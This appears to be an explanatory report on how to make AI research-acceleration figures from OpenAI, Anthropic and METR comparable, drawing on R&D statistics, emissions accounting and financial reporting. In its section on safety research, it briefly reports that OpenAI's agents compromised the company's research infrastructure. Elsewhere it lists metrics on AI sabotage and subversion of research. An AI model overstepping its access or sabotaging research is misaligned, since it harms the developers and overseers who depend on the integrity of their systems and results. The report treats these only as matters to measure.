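# Making AI research acceleration figures comparable: what research statistics, emissions accounting and financial reporting offer

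## What AI developers report about research speedup, and three older reporting systems

AI research acceleration is how much faster a company's AI research advances because AI systems do part of the work. Coding agents are AI systems that write and run programs on their own for long stretches. During 2026, they took over much of the programming at AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Two of the largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, began to publish figures on the effect, and an outside evaluator began to check some of them.

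Such a speedup can compound as better models do more of the research that yields better models, a process called recursive self-improvement. Developers have also made commitments that depend on the speed of their research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets it once capabilities advance twice as fast as their best sustained pace before AI contributed much, provided AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The difference between a speedup of 1.7 and one of 2.1 therefore has consequences, but developers have no common rule for calculating the figure.

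OpenAI said it published its data partly to help "the field move toward shared standards of measurement". Such standards already exist for other company figures. Statistical offices wanted research spending figures they could add up across countries, and investors wanted company accounts they could compare. More recently, investors and customers wanted comparable figures for greenhouse gas emissions. All three efforts produced written rules, some of which may suit AI research too.

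### What the figures of 2026 measure

OpenAI published its first detailed account, *Research acceleration* (2026), in September. It reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour as of mid-August, and that researchers were writing more code and running more experiments. A second instalment, subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed in November. Its most quoted number, as given in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), is that agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

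Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. According to Cotra, Anthropic staff say informally that internal models give them an uplift of about 12 times. In November 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they used to.

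All five are ratios, and the easiest way to see how little they have in common is to write out both halves.

| Figure | Top of the ratio | Bottom of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (OpenAI, September) | Agent running time, in eight-hour days | Workdays of human labour in the research organisation |
| 46% (OpenAI, November) | Two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished | Two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers delegated |
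| 8× (Anthropic) | Code per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | The same in 2024 |
| About 12× (Anthropic staff) | Work that staff think they do with internal models | Work that they think they would do without AI |
| About 2× (METR) | Recent growth in Anthropic's capability scores | Earlier growth in those scores |

OpenAI calculates agent-workdays by adding up how long its agents run and dividing by eight hours. An agent that runs for 24 hours counts as three agent-workdays, so 3.1 is roughly what OpenAI would record if every member of the research staff kept a single agent running around the clock. Running time measures effort. An agent stuck in a loop adds as much per hour as one that finds a serious bug, and a faster model that did the same work in half the time would lower the figure. For the denominator, OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including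 people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A developer that counted only the people who design experiments would divide by fewer workdays and get a higher number from the same agents.

Use also varies widely around the average. The median researcher at OpenAI used a little over $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices outside customers pay, while the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000. OpenAI does not present any of these figures as a measure of progress, and expects the overall pace of research to lag behind them.

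Code output, by contrast, is something people produce, but it is the wrong thing to count. Anthropic concedes that lines of code measure quantity over quality and that 8× is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The figure also depends on the comparison period. Anthropic's essay compares with 2024, whereas Tom's Hardware quotes the company as comparing with 2021 to 2025, which includes a year when output per engineer was already climbing. Counts of experiments are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments each in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power by then.

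The 46% comes closer to measuring useful work, because someone wanted the task done, but it depends heavily on what researchers choose to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) splits the November results by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Suppose two developers have identical agents with these success rates. A developer that delegates equal numbers of both tasks would report 52%, while one that delegates four coding tasks for every check would report 36%. As researchers learn to trust agents with harder work, a developer's success rate could fall while its agents improve.

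Reported success rates also depend on who decides that a task has succeeded. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier, which sorted tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. A developer that counted those tasks as failures would publish a much lower success rate.

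METR's figure differs from the others because it measures progress in the models that the research produces. It uses a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The research group Epoch AI publishes the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. The slope of the scores over time represents the pace of progress. Dividing the recent slope by an earlier one gives a ratio that can be called the progress speedup, which includes all causes of faster progress, not only AI.

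*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's finding that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the estimate was 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations: either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The estimate also depends on which of a single company's models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when recent models are added, including internal ones that outsiders cannot test.

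The spread from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from the choice of analysis and is not ordinary measurement error. Two developers with identical models and scores could choose different analyses from METR's list, and one could report almost no speedup while the other reported nearly a tripling. The index may also differ, since OpenAI's November post has a section on an "OpenAI ECI". All these scores come mostly from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how far the finding applies to messier work.

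AI's share of the speedup is contested. METR guesses about 80%, based on evidence that Anthropic largely redacted. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models themselves, does not explain the speedup. But developers also use computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company has strong reason to buy more of it when its researchers get faster. When he counts that increase separately, AI's share drops below half. If we simply split the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9 by these shares, AI alone accounts for a speedup of about 1.7 on METR's guess. On Tadepalli's estimate it accounts for less than 1.45, which is far from Anthropic's threshold.

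Anthropic's statements show how much wording can matter near a threshold. Benzinga (2026) reported that in its August Risk Report the company called its research significantly faster because of AI, but did not believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic was comparing its pace with an imagined case, whereas METR's 1.9 is a comparison with an earlier period. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was more hesitant in the confidential version. The central estimate there was just under two, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. "Less than two" was true, but most readers would have pictured a lower figure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early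 warning threshold.

The last figure, 12×, is the largest and the least documented. It refers to labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of human researchers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines an uplift of 4 to mean that the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and losing them in return for technical staff who get four hours of work done in every hour, including meetings and thinking. People who answer a quick question about their productivity probably do not have such an exact definition in mind. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and METR's previous research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

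### From labour uplift to progress speedup

A company can have both an uplift of 12 and a speedup of 2. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version. She worked backwards in three steps from the doubling to the labour uplift it would require.

The first step concerns training compute again. A model's capability depends on "effective compute", which is training compute times the gains from better algorithms. Anthropic has called these gains compute multipliers. A multiplier of 2 means that a new method gets the same result from half the computing power. Because the two factors multiply, their growth rates add. Write c for the growth rate of training compute and a for that of the multipliers, both before the speedup. If total progress doubles while training compute keeps growing as before, the multipliers have to grow k times as fast, where

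c + k × a = 2 × (c + a), and so k = 2 + c/a.

The answer is always more than 2, since algorithms must make up for the part that did not accelerate. Cotra puts it at perhaps 2.5 to 3, which in this equation corresponds to training compute growing between half as fast as the multipliers and just as fast. Because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain, she then uses a wider range of 2 to 3. The step also assumes that index points rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute; otherwise, a doubled slope does not mean a doubled growth rate.

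Researchers find better algorithms by having ideas and testing them, and the tests need their own computing power. Cotra's second step combines labour and experiment compute using a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, and gives them equal weight, so the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If experiment compute stays on its previous path, making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour (2² to 3²).

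In the last step, ideas get harder to find, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner and each new one takes more work. Before AI helped much, hiring and growing compute made up for this. If a company wants to hold a doubled pace while its human staff grows no faster than before, it needs an uplift that keeps rising. Cotra suggests that after several months the uplift might have to be around 10, though she considers substantially higher or lower values plausible.

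Running the first two steps forwards helps check how to read a labour figure. An uplift of 12 multiplies the pace of algorithmic discovery by √12, or about 3.5, which makes total progress 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast, depending on how quickly training compute was growing. An uplift of 4 makes total progress only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. Including the third step would lower these figures.

Cotra notes that her 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 from Anthropic's staff. The agreement is weak evidence, because her range is wide enough to fit many answers and the staff figure is an informal self-report of the kind METR has found unreliable.

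The middle step is the most fragile. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and research compute 0.45. Using these exponents instead of equal weights lowers the required labour uplift only slightly, from 4–9 times to about 3.5–7.4 times. The assumption about experiment compute matters much more. If a developer doubled its experiment compute relative to the old trend, the equal-weights formula would require only 2 to 4.5 times the labour for the same discovery rate. A labour uplift therefore cannot be converted into a progress speedup, or the reverse, unless the developer also discloses how its computing power grew and how much of it went to experiments. Developers regard that as some of their most sensitive information.

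### A menu of metrics

The most systematic list of what developers could report predates all this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics in March. Besides speed, the metrics are meant to track whether safety research keeps up with capabilities research and whether people can still oversee work that AI systems do.

Five of the metrics come from experiments:

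- how well AI does on test tasks drawn from AI research
- how AI alone, people alone and mixed teams compare on such tasks
- how often oversight systems catch an AI under instructions to sabotage research
- how models score on tests for misaligned behaviour
- how much less computing power it takes each year to reach a given level of performance

Two of the measures come from surveys: one asks staff for their views on AI use and productivity, and the other covers AI's role in high-stakes decisions. Three come from daily operations: how researchers spend their time, how many AI-made outputs turn out to have defects, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process. The remaining four describe the organisation: the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, how computing power is divided among activities, the share of research spending that goes to computing, and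 a list of what AI systems may do without human approval.

The list omits agent running time and lines of code, two of the figures that developers have publicised most. It includes the staff survey and the yearly saving in computing power, which is close to Cotra's compute multipliers. Chan and colleagues argue that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, but that several together can make up for one another's weaknesses.

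They acknowledge that results on test tasks are hard to compare across setups, because they depend on how the tester sets up the task and on the software around the model. Experiments with human participants are hard to compare over time, because people's skills differ. Comparisons between companies would be difficult too. If OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted all 14 metrics but each collected the data in its own way, readers would have 14 pairs of numbers and little idea what a difference within any pair meant. A list of metrics doesn't settle who counts as a researcher, what counts as success, or which models go into the data.

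### What comparability means

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) explains the reasoning behind its rules in its Conceptual Framework, which defines comparability as the quality that enables users to identify and understand how items are similar and how they differ. Comparability requires at least two items, such as two companies in the same year or one company in two different years.

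The IASB distinguishes comparability from uniformity. For information to be comparable, like things must look alike and different things must look different. Making everyone use one formula can fail on both counts. Different things would look alike if two developers both reported 3.1 agent-workdays under an identical rule, but agents at one mostly watched training runs overnight while agents at the other wrote new training code. Like things would look different if two developers had the same workload but one used a model half as fast, because that model would run for twice as long. To make the figures comparable, a standard would have to add something to the shared formula, perhaps a breakdown by type of work.

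Consistency means using the same method for the same items, from year to year or from company to company. The IASB regards it as a means to comparability rather than comparability itself. Most standards start with consistency because it is the part that rules can require directly.

Comparability is also different from accuracy. The Conceptual Framework has a separate requirement, faithful representation, under which a description should be as complete, neutral and free from error as possible. OpenAI's 3.1 may be exactly right and still be useless for comparison with Anthropic's 8×. Conversely, if staff at every developer overstated their labour uplift by the same factor, the figures would all be wrong, but a reader could still tell which company's uplift was higher. The IASB ranks relevance and faithful representation above comparability because comparability cannot make information useful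 if it is irrelevant or misrepresents its subject. This ranking matters for AI research. It would be fairly easy to get every developer to report lines of code in the same way, but Anthropic itself considers that measure a poor guide to productivity.

### The three older systems

Financial reporting is the oldest of the three. In 1934, after the stock-market crash and the bank failures that followed, the United States Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission and required listed companies to file regular accounts. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, has written the American rules since 1973. The IASB has written the international rules since 2001, when it took over from a committee that also dated from 1973, and more than 140 jurisdictions now require them for most listed companies. Companies report publicly to investors, lenders and other creditors on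 what they own and owe, what they earned, and how cash moved. The two sets of rules still differ. Under the international rules, a company must record development spending as an asset once the project meets certain conditions, while American rules treat most such spending as an immediate expense, so the same laboratory can look more or less profitable depending on where its owner lists its shares.

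By the early 1960s many governments were collecting statistics on research and development, each in its own way, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wanted totals that it could compare. In June 1963 its experts met in Frascati, Italy, to discuss a draft by the British economist Christopher Freeman. The resulting document is known as the Frascati Manual, and its seventh edition appeared in 2015. National statistical offices apply it in surveys of companies, universities and public laboratories. They ask mainly how much an organisation spends on research and how many people, in full-time equivalents, work on it. Companies answer in confidence, and the public sees totals by country or industry. The core figures measure effort, not discoveries, so the most similar AI figure is OpenAI's count of agent-workdays.

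The youngest of the three systems covers greenhouse gas emissions. Two private organisations, the World Resources Institute in Washington and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development in Geneva, launched the Greenhouse Gas Protocol in 1998. They published a standard for companies in 2001, revised it in 2004 and added one for emissions along the value chain in 2011. Companies report their emissions to investors, customers and the general public in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, sorted by how directly they control the source. Reporting began as voluntary, but official standards have since built on the Protocol. Among them is the climate standard that the IASB's sister board for sustainability issued in 2023, under which companies must use the 2004 method unless a regulator or stock exchange requires another. In practice, this system has the most in common with AI acceleration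 because companies mostly calculate their emissions instead of metering them, using records of fuel, electricity and purchases and assumptions about how much gas each unit causes.

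## Defining which work counts as AI research and development

Any ratio of agent work to human work depends on which work is counted. An agent that fixes a billing page and an agent that tests a new training method may both run for six hours, but only the second is helping to build a better model. Statistical offices have separated research and development from other work in company laboratories since the 1960s. Their method could also work for AI developers, but it has a serious flaw for this purpose, because work tends to drop out of the count once machines can do it reliably.

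### The Frascati test

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) defines research and development (R&D) as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to find new applications for existing knowledge. An activity has to meet all five of these criteria:

- **Novel:** it aims at findings that are new to the business and that nobody in the industry already uses.
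- **Creative:** it pursues original ideas, which rules out routine changes to products or processes.
- **Uncertain:** at the outset, nobody can say exactly what will come of it, or how much time and money it will take.
- **Systematic:** someone plans it, budgets for it and keeps records.
- **Transferable or reproducible:** other researchers could use or repeat the results, even if only colleagues in the same company ever see them.

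Failed experiments count as research and development, and so does secret work, as long as someone writes it down. Copying and reverse engineering do not count. The novelty requirement is hard to apply to AI developers because they hide their best methods from one another. If Anthropic spent a month finding a training trick that OpenAI had used for a year, the month would not count as research on a strict reading, because the industry was already using the trick. But Anthropic would have no way of knowing that. An AI standard would probably have to compare new work with public knowledge and with what the developer already knew.

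The OECD's Frascati Manual divides R&D into three types. Basic research seeks new knowledge with no particular application in view, and applied research seeks it with a practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge, and adds to it, to make new or better products and processes. In AI, studying why neural networks generalise would be basic research. Looking for a method that makes models lose track less often in long tasks would be applied research, and trying out that method in the next model would be experimental development. Most business "researchers" work on experimental development, according to *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (OECD, 2025), a draft supplement to the manual.

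Experimental development is narrower than product development. It ends when the five criteria no longer apply, even if the product is months from release. That point can be hard to identify, and for aircraft and weapons the OECD leaves it to "engineering judgement".

### Counting people by what they do

The OECD measures R&D staff mainly in full-time equivalents (FTEs). A person's FTE is the hours they spent on R&D in a year divided by the hours people conventionally work in that year. An engineer who spends three days a week on qualifying work and two on customer support counts as 0.6. Nobody can count as more than one, however long their hours. The totals normally exclude people below 0.1, or about 20 working days a year.

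The limit of one FTE per person does not apply to agents. *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, OpenAI staff at the 99th percentile of use regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day, spread over several agents. That is more than 7.5 eight-hour workdays of agent work per person each day.

The OECD sorts R&D staff into researchers, technicians and other supporting staff. Researchers conceive or create new knowledge, and technicians carry out technical tasks, usually under a researcher's supervision. Managers who plan the scientific side of a project count as researchers. The staff count excludes cleaners, canteen staff and central computing departments, although their costs still go into R&D spending. The OECD warns statisticians not to rely on job titles, degrees, seniority or type of contract. Someone whose contract says "researcher" may have worked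 as a technician on a given project, and the statistics should count them as a technician for that work.

Job titles are an especially poor guide to the work people do in AI. *A Cheat Sheet for Job Titles in the AI Ecosystem* (2025) compares them to a children's mix-and-match book because modifiers such as "applied" and "forward deployed" can be attached to almost any noun. A rule that listed "research engineers" would cover different kinds of work at different companies, and a developer could change its figures by renaming a team. The five criteria avoid this problem because they apply to the work rather than the title.

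OpenAI defines a researcher as any member of its research organisation. This definition also avoids job titles, but it relies on the organisation chart. The OECD accepts something similar for universities and research institutes, where statisticians may assume that most projects qualify. For businesses, it wants statisticians to check each project against the criteria. Unlike the Frascati rules, OpenAI's definition would include someone in the research organisation who only maintains finished systems and exclude an engineer in a product team who invents a faster way to run models.

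Applying criteria requires judgement, which companies may refuse to exercise. Amazon does not report R&D separately in its accounts. It told the American regulator that any dividing line would be "imprecise and inconsistent with" its way of working, because its staff research, build and maintain products at the same time. AI developers could make the same argument with some justification, but outsiders may then draw the line for them. In June 2026 the OECD began to publish its own estimate of Amazon's R&D, which it derives from the company's tax credits (*The case for timely business R&D data*, OECD, 2026).

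Developers may find agents' work easier to sort than people's, because agents leave logs that a classifier can read afterwards. For people, Chan and colleagues suggest automated time-tracking software, which a company would have to develop and which raises privacy concerns. The ratio's numerator could therefore be much more precise than its denominator.

### Machine learning, stage by stage

Software has become the main source of questions to the OECD about the manual. In 2021, software accounted for nearly 43% of the R&D that American businesses performed, so small differences in interpretation can change national totals a lot. The OECD released its draft guidance for consultation in February 2025 and published the final version that June.

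In the draft, the OECD distinguishes between software that is the goal of a project and software that supports one. If software is the goal, the programming itself must meet the five criteria, and finishing it must depend on a scientific or technical advance. New algorithms based on new techniques qualify, but new features for an existing program usually do not.

Routine supporting software, such as a program that records measurements from laboratory equipment, counts as R&D if the project as a whole is R&D, the project needs the software, and the software serves only that project. If the software has other uses, the company should count only part of its cost.

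The OECD then goes through a typical machine learning project. The table condenses its advice, including some that it gives for software in general.

| Stage | Usually counts | Usually does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Working out whether machine learning can solve a technical problem, and whether enough data exists | Legal questions and commercial requirements |
| Data preparation | Collecting, labelling and cleaning data solely for an R&D project | Data work that also serves the running business |
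| Model engineering | Designing, training and validating a model, mostly as experimental development | Customising existing models by known methods |
| Evaluation | Tests that the research needs and that settle a technical uncertainty | Tests that only confirm that a finished model works |
| Deployment | Solving new technical problems that appear in real use | Putting a finished model into service |
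| Monitoring and maintenance | Work that restarts the development cycle | Routine monitoring and fixes |

The company should judge a new AI system that automates monitoring as a separate project. The OECD treats model engineering as experimental development at best in most cases, though practitioners may call it research. The exception is a separate project that exists only to study how models behave.

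This advice suits companies that take a model from an existing library and train it on their own data, such as a fictional company in the draft that predicts soil moisture from satellite images. Much more of the model engineering at frontier developers should qualify as R&D, because they invent many of their own architectures and training methods.

It is less clear whether the final training run counts, because it makes the product that the company will sell. Under the manual's rules, building and testing a prototype counts as long as the main aim is further improvement, but making more copies afterwards does not. For costly first-of-a-kind projects that may use almost entirely existing technology, such as the first in a new line of nuclear power stations, the OECD counts only the extra cost of the experimental parts. By analogy, a training run that tries new methods at a new scale would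 count at least in part, while running the finished model for customers would not.

Debugging is a large part of what agents do, but only some of it counts as R&D. The OECD includes debugging done before the end of experimental development, such as an agent's repairs to the training code for an unfinished model, but excludes routine debugging of existing programs, such as a released app.

### Safety research and pre-release tests

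Chan and colleagues count safety and security research as part of AI R&D, alongside capabilities research. Safety and security research also qualifies under the Frascati criteria, because a new method for detecting deception in a model can be as novel and uncertain as a new method for training one.

Only some pre-release testing counts as R&D. The UK tax authority, whose advice the OECD summarises in its draft, includes testing only if the results feed back into development. The manual excludes routine tests and compliance checks, even when R&D staff carry them out. Inventing a new way to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge would therefore count, as would a simulated attack that leads the developer to retrain the model. Running a fixed set of tests to complete a release checklist would not count.

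A tester may not know in advance whether a result will lead to changes. Medicine has the same problem, and the OECD handles it by convention. The first three phases of clinical trials can count as R&D, but trials after approval count only if they bring a further scientific or technical advance. An AI standard could similarly include or exclude all pre-release testing. Either rule would be somewhat arbitrary, but developers would treat the same test in the same way.

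Reporting safety and capabilities work on separate lines would let readers see whether AI speeds up one more than the other. Some work will be hard to assign. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it tightened the environment in which it trains models. Over the following two and a half weeks, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments (training by trial and reward) on its Astra models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. Those runs probably count as R&D, since the training research needed them to continue safely, but they could arguably belong under either safety or capabilities.

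A hypothetical developer shows how much the definition of AI research and development can matter. In one month it logs 10,000 agent hours and 4,000 human hours, a ratio of 2.5, and then sorts them by whether the work meets the definition.

| Activity | Agent hours | Human hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Counts as R&D** | **6,000** | **3,000** |
| Writing and debugging code for new training methods | 2,000 | 900 |
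| Designing experiments and analysing results | 1,200 | 1,100 |
| Watching experimental training runs | 1,500 | 100 |
| Safety research | 700 | 500 |
| Pre-release tests that feed back into the model | 600 | 400 |
| **Does not count** | **4,000** | **1,000** |
| Maintaining released products | 2,200 | 400 |
| Fixed pre-release tests that only confirm results | 900 | 200 |
| Data work for the running business | 600 | 150 |
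| Adapting products for particular customers | 300 | 250 |

The ratio for R&D alone falls to 2.0 because the excluded work has four agent hours for every human hour. A rival with the same research but no products to look after would have reported a ratio close to 2.0 and, without a common definition, appeared to be behind. If the standard included all pre-release testing by convention, the totals would be 6,900 agent hours and 3,200 human hours, a ratio of about 2.2.

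### When automation makes work routine

Watching training runs is the hardest row in this table to classify. It used to take an experienced person, who could tell a harmless jump in the error rate from the start of a failure. In OpenAI's November results, as Udinmwen reported them, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs. As the agents improve further, the work becomes predictable and is no longer creative or uncertain. The OECD warns in its draft that automation may make the stages of machine learning development routine, which could "call into question" whether these projects, or major parts of them, are still R&D.

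Excluding work that has become routine makes sense for ordinary research statistics, because governments want to know how much effort goes into finding out new things. Sequencing a gene was once a research project, but laboratories now buy it as a service, and a laboratory that sends off its samples is not doing research on sequencing.

An acceleration measure, by contrast, is meant to compare how the same work gets done with and without AI. Suppose a team's monthly work took 1,000 human hours before AI. Agents then take over half of it completely, and people still need 500 hours for the rest. Since 500 human hours now achieve what 1,000 used to, the labour uplift is 2. But if a statistician excludes the automated half as routine, the comparison is between 500 hours before and 500 hours now, and the uplift is 1. Excluding routine work therefore makes a task more likely to be dropped from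 the figures as AI gets better at it.

The ratio of agent hours to human hours also changes. Without the row for watching training runs, the invented developer has 4,500 agent hours and 2,900 human hours, so its ratio drops from 2.0 to about 1.6 even though the work itself is the same.

Automating work does not always make it routine in the OECD's sense. An agent can run an experiment in an entirely standard way, but the work is not routine if nobody knows how the experiment will turn out. Experiments on open questions are therefore fairly likely to keep counting as R&D. The supporting tasks around them are more likely to be classed as routine, and agents are already very useful for those tasks. Staff at OpenAI report that agents excel at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments have seen attendance fall, and one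 has stopped holding them.

The manual would also exclude any project that AI agents conceived, ran and wrote up alone, however original the result. The OECD reasons that because routine changes do not count, "a human input is inherent to creativity", so every R&D project needs a researcher, whom it defines as a professional. This makes little difference so far. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, and high-level planning is a minimal share of what agents produce. But the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A standard for AI R&D should let an AI system fill the researcher's role before fully automated projects become common, because otherwise the most automated projects would be the first to drop out of the figures.

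### Possible repairs

The OECD's rule for supporting software offers one solution, which is to classify whole projects instead of individual tasks. Monitoring an experimental training run would then count as R&D, however routine it became, because the project needs it. Automated debugging and data cleaning would also count if they served only that project.

Projects can become routine too. If agents could adapt a model to a new language overnight with a predictable result, the whole project would fail the criteria and none of its hours would count. Under the UK advice, companies can also pick out small R&D projects within a larger commercial one, or merge several strands of work that serve the same advance. A developer could call "the next model" a single project and try to count nearly everything it does as R&D. The checks on necessity and exclusive use would exclude the billing page, but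 shared computing infrastructure would still need a rule for dividing it up.

Another solution is to choose a list of tasks in a base year and keep counting those tasks, whether or not they would still meet the criteria. Some price indices similarly track the cost of an unchanging basket of goods. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* offers a candidate list of more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The list was inspired by O\*NET, an American database that breaks occupations down into tasks, but whose own entry for computer researchers is too broad to track automation. Its six categories are deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing, and communicating the results. OpenAI has used the list to classify its agents' output, so it is workable at least inside a large developer.

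A fixed list misses new kinds of work. Chan and colleagues expect that, as agents take over more of the pipeline, people may spend more time verifying that experiments are sound. Suppose the invented developer's staff spend 800 of their 3,000 R&D hours checking agents' work, a task that barely existed in the base year. Leaving out those 800 hours gives 6,000 agent hours to 2,200 human hours, a ratio of 2.7 instead of 2.0. The higher ratio is wrong because it counts the agents' work but omits the human effort of supervising it.

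Cheap tasks can also grow without limit. OpenAI's agents produced notably more output on technical help and on monitoring runs in August 2026 than in January. If a developer has agents watch every run every minute because it costs so little, all those hours will count under a fixed list, even if the extra monitoring achieves almost nothing.

A standard could also keep the five criteria but specify whose ability the work is judged against. The test in the UK advice is whether a competent professional could readily work out a solution. An AI standard might specify a professional of 2024 working without AI, for whom much of today's routine work would still be uncertain. This seems usable for a few years, but after that fewer people will remember how hard the work was, and assessors will increasingly have to guess.

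Classifying by project looks like the best main rule. It keeps most of the automated supporting work, and developers don't have to debate every year whether each task counts. It would need a separate line for projects and tasks that counted in the base year but have since become routine. For the team with 1,000 hours of monthly work, that line would show the 500 hours that agents have taken over, and readers could calculate the uplift with or without them. The base-year list would be used only for this line, so gaps in the list would not distort the main ratio. When new tasks such as checking agents' work become common, the developer should add them to the list and publish one year's figures using both the old and new lists, so that readers can see how much of any change comes from revising the list.

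## Checking whether a shared definition produces matching figures

Two developers could adopt the same definition of AI research and still publish figures that aren't comparable. Ordinary research spending is a good test of how likely this is, because a large company may report it to the national statistical office, in its published accounts and in a claim for tax relief. In Britain, the statistical office's survey and the tax relief both use the Frascati definition of R&D. Yet in 2022 the office raised its estimate of business R&D by 60% after comparing its survey with tax data.

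### Three figures for one company

Statistical offices mostly count the research that companies carry out in the country. Published accounts cover the whole corporate group, at home and abroad. Tax authorities count spending that qualifies for support under tax law, which may include work that a company buys from someone else.

Accounting rules also determine the year in which a cost appears. The American rule that makes most R&D an immediate expense is ASC 730, which also requires companies to disclose the total. The international rule, IAS 38, treats research the same way, but development costs become an asset from the moment the company can show all of the following:

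- finishing the product is technically feasible
- the company intends to finish it and to use or sell it
- the company is able to use or sell it
- the product will probably bring economic benefits
- the company has the money and other resources to finish
- the company can measure the costs reliably

It then charges the asset against profit over the years in which it uses the product.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on R&D in a year. The survey in its home country covers only work the company does itself in that country, while the tax scheme also accepts work done there by contractors.

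| Spending, in $ million | US accounts (expense) | International accounts (expense) | Survey | Tax claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research at home: 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Early development at home: 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Development at home after meeting the IAS 38 conditions: 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| The company's own laboratory abroad: 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Work by a contractor at home: 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
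| **Total: 100** | **100** | **75** | **75** | **85** |

The international accounts and the survey both show $75 million, but this is a coincidence, because the accounts leave out late development while the survey leaves out the foreign laboratory and the contractor. Profit also differs between the two accounting rules. With revenue of $150 million and no other costs, the company earns $50 million under the American rule and $75 million under the international one. If it uses the product for the next five years, the international accounts show an extra cost of $5 million in each of those years.

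Companies under the same rule can also report different figures, because rules like these require judgement. A cautious company may judge its product technically feasible a year later than an optimistic rival would, and so record a smaller asset. The two largest AI developers differ over revenue. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer buys Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as a marketing cost. OpenAI regards Microsoft as the main provider in such sales and records only what remains after Microsoft's share. American rules permit both methods. If the customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, one developer reports revenue of $100 and the other $80. If each spent $40 on research, they would appear to spend 40% and 50% of revenue on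 it.

### Survey returns and company accounts in the United States

The economists Bronwyn Hall and William Long compared the R&D figures that American companies gave in the official survey for 1991 and 1992 with those in their annual filings to investors. The National Research Council's *Measuring Research and Development Expenditures in the U.S. Economy* (2005) describes three kinds of discrepancy they found. Some companies used the financial year for one figure and the calendar year for the other. Some included research done abroad in only one of the figures. The rest applied different definitions, deliberately or not, and Hall and Long interviewed a small number of companies to find out why. Survey returns are confidential, so they could not publish detailed tables, and it never became clear how much each cause contributed.

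Part of the difference in definitions was intentional. According to the project's grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, the survey covered only the hard sciences and engineering. In a 1993 study that the National Research Council cites, research directors at the largest firms thought the survey's definition of development was too narrow because it left out work they regarded as R&D. The statisticians also did not know who filled in the form at each company, or how that person gathered the numbers.

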